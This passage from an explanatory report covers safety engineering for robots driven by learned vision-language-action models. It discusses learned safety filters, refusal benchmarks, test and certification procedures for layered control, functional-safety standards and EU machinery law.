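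Another option is to brake along the planned path without leaving it, as SARA shield does. The arm then stays in familiar positions, but it cannot get around an obstacle that doesn't move.

### Filters learned from images

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from an open bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe geometrically. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained their spill filter inside a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. People labelled recorded images as failures or not, and a second network learned from these labels to score how close the robot was to a failure. A third network learned to estimate whether the robot could still avoid failure after each possible action. The filter scores about 7,600 actions in 10 milliseconds and picks the safe one closest to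 what the policy proposed.

A network that learns only the yes-or-no labels gives little warning before a failure, because its score jumps at the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes during training, which made the score fall gradually. In a simulated driving task, their filter kept all 100 runs safe, compared with 41 percent without a filter. Its corrections were also 45 percent smaller than those of a filter that switched abruptly to a backup policy. They prove that a gradual failure score limits how steeply the safety estimate can change. They also suggest that a gradual score is necessary, but the proof doesn't show this.

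On the real arm, no trial with the new filter ended in a spill, but 20 percent ended with the bag still on the table. All of these trials began from the same position, where the filter sometimes pushed the policy into situations that were not in its training data.

The filter's safety depends on the accuracy of the labels, the compressed images, the predictions and the learned estimates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a formal guarantee. The filter also depends on the policy above it, because the third network learned partly from that policy's actions. When the researchers left those actions out of training, the filter made erratic corrections and allowed spills in 20 percent of trials in one test. A new objective that leads to very different actions could cause similar errors, so the filter may need retraining when the policy changes.

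### Hot coffee and unsafe instructions

A collision filter can make some hazards worse. Suppose a robot arm is carrying hot coffee and somebody's forearm is in its path. Lifting the mug over the forearm avoids a collision and satisfies the barrier condition, but it puts the coffee directly above the person.

A designer can turn this hazard into a geometric rule, for example that the mug must stay at least 30 centimetres to the side of any person, which a filter can enforce like any other distance. Park and colleagues mention an earlier system by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions for such semantic constraints. But the rule only takes effect if the system identifies the mug's contents as hot. If a vision-language model misclassifies it as an empty cup, the filter's proof applies to the wrong safety envelope. Treating every cup as hot avoids this error but makes the robot take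 longer detours.

Other instructions are unsafe however the arm moves, so the robot has to refuse them. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models built for reasoning about physical tasks would refuse such instructions. Each model was given a picture and an instruction and had to decide whether the instruction was safe. The table shows how often they refused hazardous instructions.

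| Type of request | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 80% | 56% |
| Physically hazardous | 40% | 72% |
| Subtle trap | 20% | 36% |

Even the better model missed nearly two thirds of the subtle traps. The test also didn't measure how often the models refused safe requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Refusals by these models can add protection, but designers of the layers below still have to assume that some unsafe instructions will get through.

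### Training models to be safe

Cui and colleagues also tested whether VLA models can learn from examples to avoid collisions. They trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, some of which required the arm to avoid a human hand holding an object. π0.5 did best overall. When the hands and objects were unlike those in training, it completed 51.3 percent of trials safely and collided in 10.0 percent. A conventional motion planner given the exact positions of everything completed 87 percent without a collision.

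Increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced π0.5's collision rate only slightly, from 12.7 to 10.0 percent. Most of the remaining failures had causes other than collisions, often the arm hesitating, oscillating or reaching for the wrong object.

According to Huang and colleagues, *SafeVLA* instead generates unsafe situations during training and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to avoid them. Hu and colleagues object that such training usually treats safety only as a penalty, so safety, like learned force limits, may not hold in new situations.

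Huang and colleagues ran the sponge task with the filter switched off, using the π0.5 models trained on varied paths. The model trained on unobstructed paths stayed safe in 80 percent of trials with familiar obstacles and 50 percent with unfamiliar ones. For the model trained to go around obstacles, the rates were 65 and 35 percent. With the filter on, both models stayed safe in every trial. Varied training helped the robot finish its task but did not make it reliably safe without the filter.

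### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses separate models for reasoning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that talks to people, plans the task and directs a VLA model, which controls the robot. The reasoning model can also detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if they come too close. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when uncertain.

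In the model card for its on-device VLA, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends three layers of protection rather than relying on these models alone. A reasoning model should handle semantic safety, low-level controllers should handle collision-free motion, balance and force, and the robot's hardware should have its own safety functions. The built-in speed and force limits on Universal Robots' arms could serve as part of the hardware layer. Google DeepMind tested the on-device model mainly on two-armed robots that stay in one place, so the card does not cover the risks of robots that move around.

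The recommendation leaves force control to whoever builds the low-level controller. It also makes the status of the automatic stop important. Parada calls stopping for people a key requirement of collaborative safety standards, but does not say how quickly or reliably the robot stops. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates Gemini Robotics 2, described the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The new reasoning model outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), so other software has to turn its decision to stop into a motor command. If the model misses the person or responds too late, a separate layer has to stop the arm.

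## Testing and certifying the layered design

A safety layer that has to stop the arm when the model above it fails needs separate evidence that it works. The proofs behind safety filters and energy tanks assume an idealised robot, but a real one has noisy sensors, late commands and motors of limited strength. The six steps below are meant to find where these differences could hurt somebody. The example is a Panda arm that carries a mug near a person's face, with a fixed safety layer beneath a learned policy.

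### State the guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee should consist of measurable limits that hold whatever the upper layer does. For the mug arm, the guarantee could be that the motors never drive the arm faster than 0.09 m/s or press with more than 65 newtons near a face. The assumptions need numbers too: a blunt gripper, a load of at most 1 kilogram, a speed reading that is at most 2 percent off, and a safety layer that runs 1,000 times a second. The 1-kilogram load lowers the speed limit for a trapped face from 0.10 to 0.093 m/s, and the sensor error uses up most of the margin between 0.093 and 0.09 m/s.

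This step fails if nobody can check an assumption while the robot is running, or if the upper layer can violate it. For example, PaCo-VLA's proof does not cover a target that jumps, but the VLA model, which chooses the target, could make it jump. In either case, the designer has to enforce the assumption in the lower layer or weaken the guarantee.

### Measure contact force and pressure

Next, the tester lets the arm strike and squeeze a measuring device. This is typically a force sensor behind a spring and a soft pad that imitate a body part, with pressure-sensitive film on top. The tests should include the rim of the mug, the corners of the gripper and the postures in which the arm's effective mass is largest.

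A device bolted to the table measures clamped contact. To estimate the force on a body part that can recoil, the tester scales the reading down:

$$F_{\text{free}}=F_{\text{fixed}}\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

If the bare Panda hits a fixed device at 0.15 m/s, the two-mass model predicts a reading of 98 newtons. Multiplying this by the factor for a face, 0.67, gives 65 newtons. The sensor has to take readings quickly because the impact lasts only 27 milliseconds. At 100 readings a second, it could miss the peak and show 82 newtons instead of 98.

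The robot fails the test if any reading exceeds the force or pressure limit, even if the average is below it. It also fails if the force is within the limit at impact but then exceeds it because the arm keeps pushing towards its target.

### Change the objective at the worst moments

The tester then changes the target, the reward weights, the gains, the policy and the instruction while the arm is moving. The worst moments for a change include when the virtual spring is stretched furthest, when the arm is moving fastest, just before contact, and while the arm is pressing the measuring device against the table. Each test should run with both a full and a nearly empty energy tank, because a full tank can release the most energy and an empty one may cut the force abruptly. Ten such moments, five kinds of change and 20 postures make 1,000 combinations.

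The lower layer has failed if speed, force or energy exceeds its limit, however briefly. If the arm continues its old task but stays within the limits, only the upper layer has failed. A stop signal sent directly to the lower layer must work in every case.

### Send random, stale and hostile commands

Random commands reveal crude errors, such as a layer that accepts an invalid number, but they rarely produce the most harmful sequence. An undamped arm swings wider each time if its stiffness is high as it moves toward its rest position and low as it moves away. Five such swings require ten correct stiffness choices in a row. A generator that picks between the two values at random gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it has a 38 percent chance of missing the sequence in 1,000 trials.

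Hostile tests therefore use a search program that adjusts the commands to increase the measured force or energy. PaCo-VLA's adversarial test checked the damping condition but did not measure force or energy. The program should also send false information, for example that the knife is a spoon or that the nearest body part is the chest. The layer fails the test if it loosens a limit because of an unconfirmed message.

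To test how the robot handles stale commands, the tester delays, repeats and reorders messages and replays chunks from an earlier instruction. Resuming fresh commands after a gap can be as dangerous as the gap itself. If the arm pauses for half a second while its target keeps moving at 0.25 m/s, the target ends up 12.5 centimetres ahead of it. A spring of 500 newtons per metre would then store 3.9 joules, about 61 times the Panda's limit for a free collision with a face.

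### Inject sensor and timing faults

The tester also has to break the lower layer's own inputs and hardware while the robot is moving.

| Fault | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| The speed reading freezes at zero | The filter lets the arm speed up |
| The filter misses 20 updates | The motors keep applying the last command |
| The camera image arrives half a second late | The layer treats a hand's old position as current |
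| The force sensor's cable comes loose | The layer reads zero force and keeps pushing |
| The power fails | The arm sags onto the person or drops the mug |

Some of these faults leave little time to react. At zero speed, an energy filter permits any force. If the speed reading freezes at zero just as the target jumps by 20 centimetres, the motors may apply nearly 100 newtons, and the arm passes 0.15 m/s after about 8 milliseconds. A second speed measurement would have to reveal the fault before then.

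### Record every intervention

A filter that runs 1,000 times a second makes 28.8 million decisions in an eight-hour shift. The log could keep counts for most of them and full details of each intervention: the proposed command, the applied command, the sensor readings, the remaining margin and the software versions.

The most serious finding would be that the robot exceeded a limit and the log shows no intervention, because this would mean the layer did not recognise the danger. A sharp rise in interventions after a policy update is a warning rather than a failure, because the limits still hold but the robot now depends more on its last safeguard.

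### What 1,000 trials without a failure establish

If each trial fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of this is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Even a 0.3 percent rate may be too high, because an arm that touches somebody 200 times a day would fail about once every two days. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

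Repeated trials can also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the tester runs 20 set-ups 50 times each, and every set-up either always passes or always fails, there are only 20 independent results and the bound is 14 percent. If a fault appears at only one of ten switching moments, only 100 of 1,000 evenly spread trials can reveal it, so the bound for that moment is 3 percent.

The result applies only to the tested conditions. A heavier load, a new tool or any change to the lower layer requires new trials. A new policy may not require them if the tests covered every command the lower layer can receive, but the 0.3 percent figure applies only to the mix of commands in the tests. A policy that repeatedly sends commands the lower layer handles poorly could fail far more often. Because the failure rate depends on the mix of commands, a search that deliberately tries to cause failures does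 not yield a failure rate, even if it finds none.

### From a proved filter to a safety function

A *safety function* is a part of the control system that people depend on for protection from injury, and it must meet a specified level of reliability. A filter needs more than a proof that its formula is correct to qualify as a safety function, because the proof does not cover a memory fault that changes a limit of 0.09 m/s to 0.9 m/s, a processor that freezes, or a programmer's typing error. Functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with such faults, requires engineers to estimate how often hardware fails dangerously and to develop and check the software carefully to keep errors out.

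Robot makers commonly use ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d corresponds to a rate of between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required this level by default, along with a structure in which no single fault disables the protection. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 edition spells out functional safety requirements that used to be implicit. It also introduces classes of robots, each with its own requirements and test methods, so no single reliability figure applies to every robot.

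Testing alone cannot demonstrate level d. Showing fewer than one failure in a million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, by the same statistics as above, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead add up the failure rates of the parts. If speed sensing, logic and brakes contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the total is 0.6, which is within level d. If the filter also needs a camera system that fails dangerously ten times per million hours, the total rises to 10.6, which is too high for level d however good the filter's proof is.

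The practical reason to separate the learned model from the safety function is that the model is hard to certify. A vision-language-action (VLA) model with billions of parameters has no list of parts with known failure rates, and an update could invalidate earlier tests. If a lower layer with a safety rating catches the model's mistakes, the model can be wrong every hour without endangering anyone. But a shared processor, power supply or sensor can make both layers fail together, so the designer has to separate those too or show that their failure leads to a safe state.

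### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It protects consumers as well as workers, but it exempts some household appliances covered by other EU rules, and a mug-carrying arm for the home might be one of them. It also exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

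The EU machinery regulation's list of high-risk products includes safety components that use machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A second entry covers such systems when they are built into a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess whether products in both categories meet the requirements, so manufacturers cannot certify them on their own.

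The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, interprets the term to include networks that no longer learn after training, because their behaviour evolved during training. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, when they put a machine on the market, from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This suggests that "evolution" means changes after the sale. The table shows why the difference matters.

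| Design | Does it need outside assessment under these entries? |
|---|---|
| A VLA model above a fixed speed limit and stop | No, because the model performs no safety function |
| A filter that relies on a frozen network to detect people | Only on Intertek's reading |
| A filter that keeps learning during use | Yes, on either reading |

The technical requirements fit a layered design well. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A push may therefore teach the mug arm to prefer a lower path, but it must not reduce the arm's minimum distance from a face.

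Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at any time. A filter can easily enforce the movement space, but the defined task is harder to enforce when a robot accepts any instruction. An integrator faces the same difficulty when validating an application. Where appropriate, such machines must communicate what they are about to do. This could help with arms like the one in Losey and colleagues' first study, which people found no easier to predict when it learned from them.

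In automatic mode, a machine may change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided this does not create a hazard. Otherwise, a person must deliberately initiate any significant change. A manufacturer who wants the robot to switch objectives by itself must therefore show that the switch is safe.

The regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to log data on their safety decisions. These data must remain available for a year, and records of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years. The regulation does not specify whether the log must include all 28.8 million decisions in a shift.

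### Two years without AI-specific rules

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempts machinery from direct application of the high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU says the change was made because the two laws overlap.

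Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an article from the European Trade Union Confederation, objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply. The same law also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had not been moved. The confederation's stronger concern is that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the requirements over.

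The new definition of a safety component could also affect robots with learned policies. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the system only serves convenience or performance. A VLA model that drives an arm directly could meet this definition. If a safety-rated lower layer keeps the arm harmless whatever the model does, the manufacturer has a good argument that the model is not a safety component.

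### Standards for legged and humanoid robots

Robots that balance on legs or wheels fall between the existing safety standards. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised ISO 10218, still leaves out mobility hazards when an arm is part of a mobile platform, so a humanoid's arms could comply with it even though no standard covers its legs.

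ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for workplaces closed to the public. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the standard's scope as robots that need active control to stay balanced. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025), and has since become a committee draft, which national experts review. It still has several stages to pass. A separate second part is planned on integrating such robots into a workplace.

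The latest status report, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (21 September 2026), is an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide. It reports that none of five relevant ISO texts had been published. ISO 25785-1 had no publication date, and the new edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to meet the Machinery Regulation in January 2027 without a dedicated standard for walking robots.

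China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to the Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). They require the robot to update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and to recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. That speed suits walking but does not replace a contact limit, because even an arm as light as the Panda would hit a face at that speed with about 214 newtons, more than three times the limit. A draft plan from the industry ministry proposes at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by* (2026).

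### When stopping makes the robot fall

For an arm bolted to a table, the usual last resort is to cut power to the motors and let brakes hold the joints. Even this can hurt someone, because an arm that stops while pressing a hand against the table keeps the hand trapped. A humanoid has an additional problem, since it needs motor power to stay upright.

If a humanoid weighing 35 kilograms and standing 1.3 metres tall locks its joints and topples like a uniform rod, it releases about 220 joules, roughly 3,500 times the energy the Panda is allowed in a free collision with a face. Its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.1 seconds, which gives somebody nearby little time to step away.

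European Union rules require a machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop. If there is an operational reason to keep the power on, the machine must instead monitor and maintain the stopped state. A humanoid could therefore stop its arms and keep balancing. The rules also forbid moving parts from falling, which is a reason not to simply switch the robot off.

The lower layer is much more complicated for a humanoid than for an arm. Safety filters depend on a fallback that works when everything else has failed. For the arm, that can be brakes. A humanoid's fallback is a balance controller that needs power, joint sensors, an estimate of the robot's tilt and a floor to stand on, and all of these become part of the safety function. If the balance controller was trained with reinforcement learning, the learned part is no longer separate from the safety function, and it is again unclear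 what counts as self-evolving.

Balancing can also conflict with contact limits. Suppose the humanoid's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor and a push sets it moving at 0.5 m/s. In the simplest model of balance, a foot that lands 0.3 seconds later must land about 41 centimetres away to stop the fall. The foot must therefore average almost 1.4 m/s, while the Panda's average speed limit near somebody's lower leg was 0.83 m/s. If the filter slows the foot to protect a nearby shin, the robot may fall on the person instead. The designer has to decide in advance which limit to relax, and the tests need to include pushes, slippery floors and a stop command in mid-step.

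Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid that combines touch-sensitive skin with independent safety-critical control. Its Italian maker plans the first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

### Incidents and field data

The contact data for the adaptive robots in the earlier sections come from laboratories, so they cannot establish how often such robots hurt people in everyday use. That would require a count of both injuries and contacts. ContactRL's study is one of the more informative. It recorded 360 handovers, and the normal force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them. If the handovers were independent, the rate of handovers reaching 10 newtons would be below about 0.8 percent. But only 12 people took part, and if the result depends mainly on the person, the upper bound is 22 percent.

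The need for field data is growing with the number of humanoid robots. Robotics & Automation News cites a forecast of more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. If 50,000 robots each touched one person a day, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 150 failures daily.

The Machinery Regulation required EU member states to submit accident data on each high-risk category by 20 July 2025, or to state that there had been no accidents, and requires them to do so again every five years. The first round probably contains little about the two machine-learning categories because they are new. The safety logs that the regulation requires will not automatically fill this gap, because manufacturers keep them solely to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That provision gives injured workers and outside researchers no right to see them.
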